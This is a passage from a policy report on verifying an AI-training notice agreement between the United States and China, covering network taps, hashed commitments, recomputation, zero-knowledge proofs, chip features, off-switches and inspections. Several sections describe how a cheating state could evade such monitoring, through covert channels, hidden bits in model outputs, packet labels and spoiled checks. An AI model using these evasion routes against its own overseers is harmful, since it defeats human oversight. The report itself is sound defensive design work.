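A satellite can show that a data centre is running, and a chip register can list the chips inside, but neither shows what the chips compute. The verifier needs evidence from inside the building, where the records contain customers' conversations, companies' methods and sometimes government work. Engineers have designed ways to test these records without showing them to the verifier. The designs are most complete for inference and less complete for training, which is what a notice rule covers. Nobody has tested a whole system against a state determined to defeat it.

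The basic method comes from Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), which proposed that developers save snapshots of a model's weights during training and record the data used between them. A verifier could then choose a few stretches of the run and repeat them to check whether the training described leads from one snapshot to the next. In Shavit's scheme, the chips log fingerprints of the weights, but some later designs put the recording device on the network cable so that neither state has to trust the other's chips.

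### One check from start to finish

Suppose a Chinese data centre answers a customer's question about a tax form in March, and in May American verifiers want to confirm that the chips were doing inference when it answered. Cankaya's design, published in June 2026, checks this in seven steps.

1. The chips sit in an isolated group that can reach the outside world only through a monitored cable. This protects the verifier, since work that bypassed the cable would leave no record.
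2. A network tap, a device on the cable that the United States relies on, sends the verifier only commitments to the passing traffic, so China's secrets stay in the building. The tap cannot tell a tax question from a software update.
3. The owner of the data centre receives a copy of everything the tap sends out, computes the same commitments from its own records and compares the two sets. This protects China against a device that sends out something extra.
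4. In May, the verifier picks some of the commitments at random. The owner could not know in March which ones these would be, so it could not keep honest records for those alone.
5. The owner feeds the matching records into a sealed set of computers on site, which recompute the commitments. This protects the verifier against altered records.
6. The sealed set contains at least three separate systems. China trusts one, the United States another and a third party the last. Each repeats the work, compares its answer with the recorded one and tests whether the work obeyed the rule, so neither government has to believe the other's machine.
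7. If the three systems agree, a short result in a fixed format leaves the room, and both governments see it. For a record that passes, the result may contain only the commitment that the verifier picked. If the systems disagree, nothing leaves and the two sides investigate. This stops an American machine from sending out the customer's question or the model's weights.

A commitment of this kind is a 256-bit number calculated from the data with a public formula. Changing one letter of the record changes the number completely, and nobody knows a practical way to find different data that gives the same number. The owner therefore cannot rewrite the record between March and May.

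The verifier cannot run the formula backwards to recover the data, but it can guess the data and check whether the commitment matches. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) examines this risk for chatbots, which often send their answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each commitment covered a single token in a predictable wrapping, the verifier could calculate the commitments for all of a model's roughly 200,000 possible tokens in advance and look up every word of the answer. Longer sequences are much harder to guess, but one specialised chip could still find any meaningful sequence of fewer than seven tokens in a month. The paper therefore recommends sending at least ten tokens together or making each commitment cover about 100 packets of data.

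### Why each side brings its own machines

Neither government would trust a processor that the other had supplied. Researchers have sabotaged a chip by altering only the chemical treatment of its silicon, a change that even an electron microscope would hardly reveal. According to Cankaya, nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both rivals could trust, and succeeded only with very simple chips. Cankaya's design therefore does not require both sides to trust the same processor.

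Both sides still have to trust a few simple optical parts, such as the splitters that give each government a copy of what the other's device sends. A splitter consists of glass fibres fused together so that light entering one comes out of two. An inspector can examine it under a microscope, and it has no circuits in which to hide anything.

The tap could still send a hidden message through the timing of its signals. The owner therefore passes the tap's commitments through its own equipment, which sends them on at times the tap does not control. The owner could then alter the commitments, so another splitter returns a copy to the tap for comparison.

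Repeating a large model's computation takes powerful AI chips, which are too complicated for even one government to inspect fully. Cankaya suggests that each government use a small, simple computer to control these chips. The computer gives the AI chip the recorded question but not the recorded answer, then compares the two answers itself. A sabotaged chip without access to the recorded answer can produce it only by doing the computation.

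*Verification for International AI Governance* proposes instead doing the recomputation in one data centre that both states have verified, which would handle confidential data from many sites. This would leave fewer rooms to guard, but sensitive records would have to be sent there, and Cankaya would prefer that even encrypted records not leave their original site.

### Getting the same answer twice

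The sixth step works only if a model gives the same answer when it repeats the same work. Often it doesn't, because computers round numbers, and rounding can make a total depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps four digits. If it adds 0.4 to 1,000, it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,001 after rounding. An AI chip adds enormous quantities of numbers, in an order that depends partly on how many requests it is handling together. A tiny difference in a total can change one word of an answer and then everything after it.

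The owner can remove most of this uncertainty by recording the type of chip, the exact version of the model, the software, how the chips divided the work and how many requests they processed together. Only this last number changes from moment to moment. With such details, Cankaya reproduced the results of Qwen3 4B, a small Chinese model, using slow proof-of-concept software that imitates the original chip's arithmetic. More promisingly for an agreement with China, the Chinese developer DeepSeek has published code that makes inference on its much larger V4 model exactly repeatable, apparently with little loss of speed.

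If the verifier accepted answers that were only nearly right, the owner could hide a message in its choice among the acceptable versions. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* centres its design on this problem. The verifier picks an output at random and checks how well a permitted computation, given the recorded inputs, predicts each token. A token predicted with certainty has no room for a hidden message, one predicted with 50 per cent probability has room for one bit, and one predicted with 99 per cent probability has room for about a seventieth of a bit. The sum of these amounts gives an upper limit on how much unexplained information can leave.

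The same design offers three ways to repeat the computation confidentially. The owner can do it inside an enclosure that the verifier controls, the verifier can do it inside an enclosure that the owner controls, or the owner can supply a zero-knowledge proof. So far the design includes only a rough plan for a prototype.

Cankaya and colleagues estimate how much could leak with present methods. In tests on a 30-billion-weight model, a check that tolerated rounding differences left room for about 0.1 bits of hidden data per token. If 200,000 chips each produced 2,000 tokens a second, the owner could smuggle out 40 megabits a second, enough to move a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is a worst case, in which every chip is busy and the owner controls every answer. Repeating the computation exactly should greatly reduce the leak. A hundredfold cut, for instance, would lengthen the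 transfer to seven or eight months.

### Recording everything that crosses the boundary

Repeating the work does not stop a sender from hiding messages in the labels on network packets. These labels contain numbers that the sender can choose freely, such as the port from which a connection starts, and the choice could serve as a code. For data centres with 100,000 chips or more, Cankaya and colleagues therefore propose a gateway that records the traffic and replaces these numbers with random ones. To keep either government from controlling the randomness, each government's device first commits to a number, then both reveal their numbers and the gateway combines them. Neither side can change its number after seeing the other's, so the result is random as long as one side is honest.

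The owner has to keep everything that the commitments cover. The paper's estimate for 100,000 chips is up to 1,260 petabytes a year, which would fit on hard drives costing about €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of such a data centre. The storage estimate is deliberately high because it assumes that every token travels in its own packet with some 200 bytes of wrapping. Cost therefore seems a minor objection to keeping the records for a year compared with the risk of theft.

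The gateway makes it hard to get the result of a secret training run out of the building, which removes much of the benefit, but it does not stop the chips from carrying out the run. The run would still breach a notice rule, which forbids the secret run itself, and the owner could use the finished model inside the building. A short message, such as the answer to one important question, might also get out. The gateway also cannot check incoming messages, because customers' questions vary too much.

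No one has yet tested the design empirically. A simulation of the cleaning step handled 39 megabits a second, about 2,500 times too slow for a typical data centre link, but other researchers have built devices that clean traffic at full speed. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a few engineers could build a demonstration in a few months.

### How many records to check

The verifier does not have to repeat all the work. If a fraction f of the records hides a breach and the verifier checks n records at random, each check misses with probability 1 − f and all of them miss with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance of finding at least one breach is therefore

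P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If 0.1 per cent of the records hide a breach, the probability that 3,000 checks all miss is 0.999^3,000, or about 5 per cent. The verifier therefore has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one breach.

| Records checked | If 1% hide a breach | If 0.1% hide a breach |
|---|---|---|
| **100** | 63% | 10% |
| **300** | 95% | 26% |
| **1,000** | 99.996% | 63% |
| **3,000** | almost 100% | 95% |
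| **10,000** | almost 100% | 99.995% |

The formula does not include the total number of records, so as long as the fraction stays the same, 3,000 checks give as much assurance about ten billion records as about a million.

A single hidden run of fixed size takes up a smaller fraction of a country's chip time as the country acquires more chips. In the earlier example of a million chips, a run of 10^26 FLOP took up 0.8 per cent of a year's chip time. If every record covered the same amount of chip time, about 375 checks would have a 95 per cent chance of finding the run. With seven million chips, the verifier would need about 2,600. Both numbers are small for an automated system, so the difficulty lies in the assumptions behind the formula.

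The figure of 3,000 checks assumes that the verifier recognises a breach whenever its machines repeat a record that hides one. If it recognised only half of such records, it would need about 6,000 checks. This should be a fairly mild problem for a notice rule, because a record presented as inference either reproduces the model's answers or does not. Judging whether somebody used a chatbot for propaganda would be much harder. Broken hardware and software errors will also cause mismatches, so the two governments would need an agreed way of investigating them.

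The records must also be chosen at random, because an owner who could predict the choice would falsify only the records that would not be checked. The owner might also suspect a verifier that always picked the hours when the army was using the chips of spying rather than looking for violations. The two governments could solve both problems by choosing the records with the same joint method that produces the gateway's random numbers.

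The hardest assumption to satisfy is that the records are complete. A tap records only what crosses the cable, and a training run inside an isolated group of chips might send almost nothing across it. The verifier would then have no false record to pick. It would see only that the chips had delivered fewer answers than they could have, and the owner could say they had been idle.

### Finding work that left no record

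Keeping the isolated groups small helps with this problem. For inference, Cankaya suggests groups of a few hundred chips. At the speed and rate of use assumed earlier, 400 chips would need about 20 years to reach 10^26 FLOP, and a faster run that combined several groups would leave records on the tapped cables. A state that did all its inference in such groups could therefore give good evidence that those chips had not done a notifiable run.

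The verifier can also test whether chips were really idle by filling their memory with random data and then asking for random pieces of it, with a deadline too short for the chips to fetch the answer from somewhere else. Memory full of random data has no room for a hidden model. Cankaya estimates that filling the working memory of a whole group of chips would take tens of minutes, and filling its disks hours. The chips could do no other work in the meantime, so the owner would probably accept such tests only occasionally.

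Power consumption is another clue, though a weak one by itself. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) calculates how much hidden work could escape a verifier who reads the power meter and checks what kind of arithmetic the chips are doing. The limit is loose because the verifier does not know exactly how much energy the declared work should have used. Repeating that work and measuring its energy use precisely could tighten the limit by about 70 per cent. But the assumed precision comes from comparing chips of a single type, and energy use probably varies more between chip generations and cooling systems.

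Sites that carry out large training runs are harder to monitor. Thousands of chips exchange data constantly during training, so the parties must either draw one boundary around the whole cluster or put taps on its fast internal connections. A single boundary gives up the advantage of small groups. Internal taps would capture the training traffic directly but would have to handle far more data, and Cankaya expects they could record only random samples of it. Amodo is still studying whether simple splitters work on the fastest of these connections.

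A notice rule may require less from these sites than other rules do. Once a state has announced a large run at a site, the verifier has little reason to look for a hidden one there, unless the site has more chips than the announced run requires. The two governments could therefore agree to treat any site that does not use small groups as a training site that must give notice. This would produce some unnecessary notices, but the governments could postpone the hardest monitoring problem until the tools were better.

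### Why a cheat who must stay hidden is easier to deter

A state that wants to keep the benefits of an agreement while breaking it has to avoid detection every time it cheats, unlike a hacker who doesn't mind being noticed and can keep attacking until one attempt succeeds. The cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell call such a state a covert adversary, and Cankaya builds the design around their idea. The verifier can deter this kind of adversary without making cheating impossible, as long as the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from getting caught is larger than what the state expects to gain.

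Even weak checks can achieve this if they continue long enough. Suppose each day's checks have a 2 per cent chance of catching a hidden training run. Over the 145 days that 20,000 chips need to reach the threshold, the overall chance of catching it rises to about 95 per cent. On the twelfth day it passes 20 per cent, the level that removed the average gain from cheating in the earlier invented example.

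A state cannot escape detection by switching off the monitor, because the verifier would notice that the commitments had stopped. To cheat undetected, the state would have to make the device produce false commitments that passed every later check.

However, the calculation assumes that a cheating state faces a new risk of detection each day, which might not be true of a skilled one. Such a state could build a copy of the monitoring system, practise on it in secret and use only a method that had worked every time. If that method also defeated the real system, cheating for 145 days would be no riskier than cheating for one. Cankaya proposes several layers of protection built by different parties, so that a cheat has to defeat all of them at once. This makes cheating less likely to succeed, but nobody can yet quantify by how much.

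The argument also protects the verifier better than the owner, because a government caught with a secret training run may face sanctions before the model is finished, whereas one caught stealing a model's weights still has them. Cankaya therefore sets different standards for the two dangers. Leaks from the ordinary chips to their owner are tolerable below about a kilobit a second, because a two-terabyte model would take 500 years to leave at that rate. Even a few bits leaked from the sealed room to the verifier might matter, but the room can be small, perhaps three racks of computers, so the owner can guard it far more strictly than the whole data centre.

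### What a yes or no can give away

Even a fixed answer can leak information. An American machine in the sealed room could deliberately produce a wrong result so that the systems disagree and no answer comes out. Cankaya counts each such failure as one bit of leaked information and wants the two sides to agree on how many they will tolerate.

One bit may be too low an estimate. If the room carries out 1,000 checks a day, the machine can convey about ten bits by choosing which one to spoil. At one failure a day, it could leak a 256-bit encryption key in 26 days. If the systems instead reported one verdict on the whole day's checks, the machine could leak at most one bit a day, but the verifier would not know which record had caused an honest error.

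Daley wants a technical body to test for such leaks, including what a rival could learn by asking many questions, before governments rely on any device. The work on six limited tasks shows that researchers can measure leakage, but a laboratory test cannot reproduce everything else a rival state knows.

### Replacing the sealed room with mathematics

With zero-knowledge proofs, no American machine would need to handle Chinese records. The owner would prove that it knows private data, such as a model's weights, for which a stated computation produces a given output from a given input. The verifier would check the proof without learning anything else about the data. The bubble detectors for nuclear warheads use the same principle, but they protect secrets with physics rather than mathematics.

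The main drawback is the extra computation. In one published test, an Nvidia A100 chip took 803 seconds to prove that a model with 13 billion weights had processed 2,048 tokens, which the chip could normally do in moments. Proving only a random sample of requests reduces the total computation. Cankaya calculates that 100 chips in a fleet of 200,000 could produce about 11,000 such proofs a day. If none failed, the verifier could say with 95 per cent confidence that less than 0.028 per cent of the day's requests broke the rule. A model 100 times as large would need 1,000 chips for the same assurance, if proving time keeps growing at the rate seen in the tests.

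*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that checks only small parts of a computation instead of proving all of it. The method relies on the fact that models which behave differently also differ in their internal calculations. It produces proofs much faster than a leading alternative, though the proofs are somewhat larger. The verifier sees some of the model's internal values, so two rival states would have to add further protection.

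Proofs of training are at an earlier stage. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes systems that prove each step of training and combine the proofs into a single certificate for the whole run. It calls fine-tuning, in which a developer adjusts a small part of a finished model, the natural place to start, because most of the weights stay fixed. Other systems prove only a chosen property of the finished model, such as how well it performs on inputs that an auditor picks. That proof takes no more work for a longer training run, but it doesn't show how much computation the developer used.

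In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) argue that proofs seem impractical for the largest training runs only because of how researchers have tried to build them. Earlier systems usually proved a simplified version of the arithmetic, whereas theirs would prove the calculations the chips performed. The developer would first commit to a private description of the planned training. During the run, it would commit to intermediate results while observers recorded the traffic between machines. The system would then produce three kinds of proof, showing that the run began as described, that its steps followed correctly, and that it kept to an agreed rule throughout.

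The third kind could be very useful for a notice rule. A developer could prove that a run's total was still below the threshold without revealing the model's design, and the other state would not have to wait for the run to end. Peigné and colleagues expect a usable proof of concept within about 36 months, around the middle of 2029, and estimate that it would add less than 10 per cent to the work of training. They expect specially designed chips to take six to ten years.

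Building a negotiating timetable on this estimate would be a mistake. It comes from the system's designers, who list thirteen open problems in research and engineering. It also covers only dense models, which use every weight at every step, while some leading models, including DeepSeek's V4, use only part of their weights at a time. In addition, a proof can cover only a run that the developer admits to.

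### What engineers have built

Parts of the system are already in commercial use. The German stock exchange uses 60 devices to copy and time the traffic on its network, partly because regulators require exact records. But the exchange owns its devices and wants them to work, while a monitored state might want them to fail.

*AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes two projects aimed at AI agreements. Amodo is building a pilot on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. It combines network taps with DiFR, a method of repeating inference that tolerates small rounding differences. The startup Lucid Computing runs a testbed on servers with H100 chips inside a research cluster. A government-funded team chooses how to test the testbed's monitoring, attacks it and publishes the results, including failures. The article gives no measurements from either project.

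Lucid's arrangement is the more informative of the two for a government deciding what to trust, because the people who build the monitors do not control the tests. But one rack is far smaller than a national system, and a friendly team of attackers lacks the budget and secret methods of a major intelligence agency.

*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), the organisers' account of a May 2026 meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers on the state of the field, says that current methods appear good enough to prove which version of a model is running. It adds that companies have their own reasons to want this, such as detecting tampering by insiders. A notice rule depends on evidence about training, including how much computation a developer used, which the account lists as a direction for future research.

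### What remains unproven against a hostile state

Every design that relies on taps works only if the monitored cable is the only way for data to get out. A state that owns the building might try to send signals by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya recommends filters, enclosures and deliberate interference, which would limit these signals but not eliminate them. Governments already build rooms shielded to very high standards, but only a few, and workers assemble and test the best power filters largely by hand. Nobody has shown that a factory could produce adequate protection for hundreds of data centres at an acceptable price. Cankaya wants the whole system to cost less than 10 per cent of the price of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent.

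Researchers have also tested the components mostly one at a time. A tap may record correctly and a recomputation may match, yet the combination could fail where one device passes data to the next. On the other hand, a weakness in one layer may not matter if another layer detects the cheating. Only a long trial of a complete system, with well-funded attackers on both sides, could show which is more common.

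Guards or cameras would have to watch everyone who entered the data centre and every machine they touched. Cankaya has not settled how the two governments would install and power their devices in the sealed room, or whether the verifier's end of the cable should be inside the building, beside it or in another country.

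## Who would own the monitors and admit the inspectors?

A monitor in a Chinese data centre would be in a company's building, attached to chips that Huawei or Nvidia designed, but the United States would depend on it for evidence. The two governments would therefore have to agree on who builds the monitor, who may open it and who may enter the building to check it. They could rely on features inside the chips, on devices that each side adds to existing machines, or on human inspectors.

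| | Who supplies it | Who could misuse it | Time to deploy | What the host gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Features inside chips** | Chip designers such as Nvidia and Huawei | The designer, or a government that can give it orders | About six to eight years for new features | Control over its own machines |
| **Added devices** | Each government, through its contractors | The supplier, to leak secrets; the owner, to feed in false data | Perhaps months for the first devices, longer for a whole country | Freedom to repair and rearrange machines |
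| **Inspectors** | The two governments | Inspectors who spy; hosts who obstruct | As soon as laws and access rules exist | Its sole say over who enters |

### Features inside the chip

Some commercial chips already offer attestation, a signed statement by a chip about what it is or what it is running. Nvidia fuses secret keys into each H100 during manufacture, which the chip can use to sign reports about its software. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI hardware by readiness. Commercial attestation is close to ready, but a version that could resist tampering by a state with the chip in its own laboratory still needs research. The H100's protected mode also doesn't cover many chips working together, so it can't be used to verify a large training run.

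A chip can also help to prove where it is. A server at a known place sends it a random number, the chip signs the number with its key and returns it, and the server times the exchange. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip from a server in Singapore takes less than 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres, which rules out mainland China. A slow reply proves little, since a busy network can also cause one. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years. But the test locates only the key, so if a laboratory extracted the key and left it in a small device in Singapore, the chip itself could be anywhere.

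Location checks would help keep a chip register accurate, but a notice rule also needs a count of operations. The H100 has counters that record operations, but its makers intended them for finding faults, and software can access them. A more secure design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, which puts a second processor in a sealed case with the AI chip. The second processor would monitor all instructions and data going in and out, count the operations and erase its secret keys if anyone opened the case. Nobody has yet built one and tested it against physical attack. Baker and colleagues group FlexHEGs with added devices because some versions could fit around existing chips.

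New features inside chips would take longer. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the new chips to become common. If work began now, they would be common between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari warns that chip manufacturing may by then have spread to too many countries for anyone to insist on such features, and estimates that the opportunity to do so will end between about 2032 and 2036. This matters most to a government that wants to impose features on the chips it exports. Washington could not impose them on Huawei's chips even before then, but under a bilateral agreement each government could order its own chipmakers to add them.

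### Why neither side trusts the other's chips

If a Huawei chip in Inner Mongolia reported that it was doing inference, American officials would wonder whether Huawei had designed it to send false reports. They might believe the same report from an Nvidia chip, but then Chinese officials would wonder what else the chip was sending. Chinese officials would also have reason to doubt every report from chips in Virginia, which are American designs.

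Neither government could settle such doubts by examining the chips. According to *Verification for International AI Governance*, nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, and watching its design and manufacture would expose some of the industry's most valuable secrets. Ansari points out that even a state would struggle to alter thousands of finished chips one by one, whereas sabotage during design or manufacture affects every chip in a production run. A state with its own chip designers is well placed to carry out such sabotage.

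Chinese authorities voiced suspicions about foreign chips in 2025. In May, American lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on advanced chips to catch smugglers. On 21 July, China's Ministry of State Security warned that foreign chips might contain backdoors (hidden means of access) and suggested using domestic chips for sensitive posts. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan then proposed exploring location checks. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain backdoor risks in the H20, a chip it sold in China. The regulator's statement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), cited the American calls for tracking but gave no technical evidence of a backdoor.

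In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia denied that its chips had any of these and argued that a built-in off-switch would help hackers. Its example was the Clipper chip, a 1993 American encryption chip with a backdoor for the government. Researchers soon found serious flaws in it. Nvidia had a commercial reason to make this argument because it wanted to keep selling to China, but the example is fair.

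Despite this suspicion, China allowed three of its largest technology companies to buy Nvidia's H200 in January 2026, according to a Reuters report cited by the Washington Examiner. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that the Chip Security Act passed a US House committee in March, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to China. The bill would accept inspections, company statements or location signals from the chips.

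The American semiconductor industry's association called the bill's tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do the tracking, according to *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December a Senate committee chairman cleared three chip-export bills to join the annual defence bill. The main one would stop Nvidia from selling its more advanced Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

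Nvidia meanwhile began some tracking of its own. In December 2025 it had announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips and could indicate which country they are in, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to use the software (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). Chinese officials could reasonably expect other optional reporting features to become mandatory too. They would also notice that none of these measures is mutual, since they help Washington find chips abroad but give Beijing no information about chips in America.

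### A monitor that reports and a switch that stops

Fortune (2025) reports that the Chinese regulator worried outsiders could track the H20 and turn it off remotely. Foster's original plan included both powers. Reuters reported that he wanted rules for tracking chips and for preventing unlicensed ones from starting up.

The later bill is milder. *The Chip Security Act*, from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, states that the bill explicitly forbids kill switches, but the clause it quotes says only that nobody may read the act as requiring one. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* says the draft prohibits features that disable a chip "without due process" and leaves the question of slowing chips down to a later study. These limits may satisfy an American company, but Beijing would know that Congress could change them.

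One kind of off-switch consists of thousands of small circuits on the chip. Each controls some essential function and stops working unless it regularly receives a new signed licence. Ansari reports that 10,000 such circuits would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100. In another design, a chip without a licence drops to 1 per cent of its normal speed. At that speed, the 145-day training run in the earlier examples would take almost 40 years.

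If a reporting monitor breaks down or the two governments quarrel, the verifier loses evidence, but with an off-switch the owner may lose the use of a data centre, and so may any hospitals, banks or army units that depend on it. A rival could threaten to shut down the data centre in a dispute over Taiwan, and anyone who stole the signing key might be able to shut it down too. An off-switch therefore limits a state's freedom to develop and use AI, even if the rule it enforces only requires the state to give notice.

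To prevent abuse, Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Other researchers propose that a large training run should start only when all parties have signed. These safeguards work badly with two parties. If both governments must sign before a run starts, either can block the other's training, and a rule meant only to require notice becomes a ban whenever relations are poor. If both must agree before a chip is stopped, a state that is cheating can refuse. A third government could have the deciding vote, but that would give it power over both rivals' industries.

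*Verification for International AI Governance* suggests that rivals might accept the power to disable each other's chips, much as they accept mutual vulnerability in nuclear deterrence. That is conceivable for a cap on training, where each state has a lot to lose if the other cheats, but it is far too much to concede for advance notice. Joint signing is also the least developed of Ansari's mechanisms. It has no prototype, and nobody has worked out what should happen when a signatory fails to respond.

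Ansari nevertheless considers remote disablement well suited to bilateral agreements because it gives leverage that continues after a chip is sold. But that leverage belongs to the country that sold the chip, so this is a better argument for enforcing export controls than for an agreement between equals.

### Devices that each side adds

Ansari's list has no separate entry for the network taps described earlier, so it makes the technology for a bilateral agreement look less ready than it may be. *Verification for International AI Governance* estimates that engineers could design, build and install devices outside the chips in as little as several months of focused work, although it leaves open how long a whole country would take. These devices do not need the most advanced chips, so the two states could make them together in an older factory. Alternatively, each state could supply its own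 devices and let the other test them.

*Verification for International AI Governance* proposes that engineers from both sides examine each tap at the same time, in a building that both sides guard. Testing the taps in turn would not work. If American engineers took a tap back to their own laboratory after Chinese engineers had approved it, China would suspect them of altering it, and the Americans would have the same worry if the order were reversed.

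Once the devices are in place, any repair might create a way around the monitor. Suppose a data centre has 20,000 chips and 5 per cent of them fail each year. The owner would replace about three a day, and the verifier might want an inspector present each time. The parties could reduce the disruption by switching off broken chips and replacing them once a week, though this would leave about 20 chips idle by the end of the week.

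Armed forces also need to keep the locations of their sites secret, because an enemy could attack any site it could find. *Verification for International AI Governance* describes a speculative solution, in which both sides inspect a small data centre inside a shipping container, seal it and let the owner move it to a secret place. Sensors would keep reporting that the seal was intact, through a network that hid where the signal came from. But a rival might find the container by setting off small tremors in several places and recording when the sensors detected each one. Less precise sensors would make this harder. A notice rule could avoid the problem if a container held too few chips for a run that required notice.

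### What inspectors may do

Physical inspection is the only verification method in Ansari's list that states could use without further development, but it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

Routine visits would follow a schedule and cover only declared sites. Inspectors would compare serial numbers with the register, examine the seals on monitors and trace cables to check that none bypassed a tap. The host would know what they would inspect and could move sensitive work out of the way beforehand.

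A challenge inspection takes place at short notice at a site the verifier chooses, which may be one the host never declared. Inspectors would rarely catch a secret training run in progress, because the host could stop it in minutes. Hardware is harder to hide, since ten thousand chips in servers of eight fill 1,250 heavy machines, and a satellite might well see the lorries that took them away. Challenge inspections are therefore better for checking how many chips a building holds than for finding out what they were doing.

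Managed access can settle some questions without a visit to the most sensitive rooms. Suppose American officials suspect that a military building contains an undeclared AI data centre. Their inspectors might first inspect only its transformers and generators. If these could supply no more than two megawatts, the building could run about 2,000 H100s, which would need four years to reach 10^26 FLOP. The inspectors could then leave without entering the server room. If these could supply 20 megawatts, the host would have to show the inspectors more, perhaps by letting them count covered racks.

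The rules also have to prevent either side from using inspections to harass the other. An annual limit on challenge inspections would make each side choose them carefully, as the quotas in nuclear treaties did. States may be reluctant to request any. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows challenge inspections, but no member requested one in its first 25 years. The threat of inspection may have deterred violations, or governments may have thought a request would be too hostile.

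Mixed teams could make a visit less threatening. The verifier's engineers would work with escorts from the host country and perhaps specialists from a third country. The host would want to reject people it suspected of spying, but the agreement would have to limit such refusals, or the host could use them to block every visit.

For cases that software cannot settle, *Verification for International AI Governance* suggests letting a human assessor examine secret records and answer each question only with yes or no, possibly by raising a flag that outside observers could see. Because the assessor would remember the records, they might then have to avoid working for governments or AI companies for some years. In an extreme case, they might have to live in isolation for years, which would usually be unworkable. Microsoft and Huawei already use milder arrangements, letting government experts examine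 their source code in tightly controlled rooms.

### A joint secretariat and a shared data centre

Someone must keep the chip register, receive notices, arrange visits and store the commitments from the monitors. Daley gives much of this work to a jointly controlled technical body. *Verification for International AI Governance* leaves open whether an agreement needs an institution, but describes institutions as most valuable when three or more states must cooperate. For two states, a small secretariat with equal numbers of American and Chinese staff might be enough.

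Equal numbers can lead to deadlock, so routine work should not require a vote. A lottery could choose the sites to visit, and a request for a challenge inspection could take effect automatically if it was within the annual limit. The secretariat could report its staff's findings and leave the two governments to decide whether they amounted to a breach.

The two sides would probably disagree about who should carry out the checks. A verifier gets better information from its own inspectors, but a host would rather have its own regulator do the work and let the other side review the regulator. They could compromise by having the host's officials handle the machines while foreign inspectors watch.

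Some checks require computers that neither side controls alone. *Verification for International AI Governance* suggests putting the jointly verified data centre described earlier in a neutral country, preferably, with both sides inspecting the hardware and guarding the building. Nothing would enter or leave without both sides' consent, and each could review the other's code before it ran. Each might also keep the right to wipe or destroy the machines' memory if someone attacked the building. The host country could still seize the site, but having sites in several countries would limit the damage.

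The parties could start building such a centre immediately, although some of its security problems have no publicly known solution. They could later also train their own models there. A state that left the agreement would then risk losing the machines there. That risk would make its promise more credible, but it would also greatly reduce the state's independence, which a notice rule does not justify. Cankaya proposes a sealed room in the inspected building, containing machines from both sides. This would at least keep secret records in their own country.

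### What each government could make its companies do

Because companies own most of the machines, each government needs legal power over them. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. Ansari takes the order as evidence that such reporting is administratively possible, but nobody tested how accurate the reports would be if a company wanted to deceive the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so a lasting reporting requirement would probably need an act of Congress.

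Any such act would have to respect the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and protects business premises as well as homes. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that workplace safety inspectors need a warrant if the owner refuses to let them in. A judge can grant one based on a neutral inspection plan, without evidence of a violation. Choosing sites at random from the chip register would probably count as such a plan, so routine visits look feasible. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the court held that hotels must have a chance to seek a neutral review before they hand over their guest records. The court exempts a few closely regulated trades, such as mining and gun dealing, from the usual warrant rules, but it has not exempted data centres.

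Challenge inspections face a higher barrier. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, if an owner refuses a challenge inspection, American officials need a criminal search warrant based on probable cause. If Congress used the same model for AI, a Chinese request would need enough evidence to persuade an American judge, and Beijing might not want to reveal how it obtained that evidence. A treaty could not remove the constitutional limits on searches, as the Supreme Court made clear in *Reid v. Covert* (1957).

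American law may also affect who should own the monitors. In *Loretto v. Teleprompter Manhattan CATV* (1982), the Supreme Court ruled that New York had taken a landlord's property by making her accept a cable company's equipment on her roof, and that she was owed compensation. A company that owns a data centre could make a similar claim about a government-owned tap. The claim would be weaker if the law made the company buy and own the tap, but the verifier would then have less reason to trust the tap.

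Chinese regulators have broad powers over companies. Geopolitechs explains that the Cybersecurity Law and the Data Security Law let officials summon a company and order it to fix a security risk, and the Personal Information Protection Law lets them require an outside audit. The fines it mentions are small, at most 500,000 yuan (about $70,000), but a failed security review can hurt a company more. After the American memory maker Micron failed one in 2023, some Chinese companies had to remove its products.

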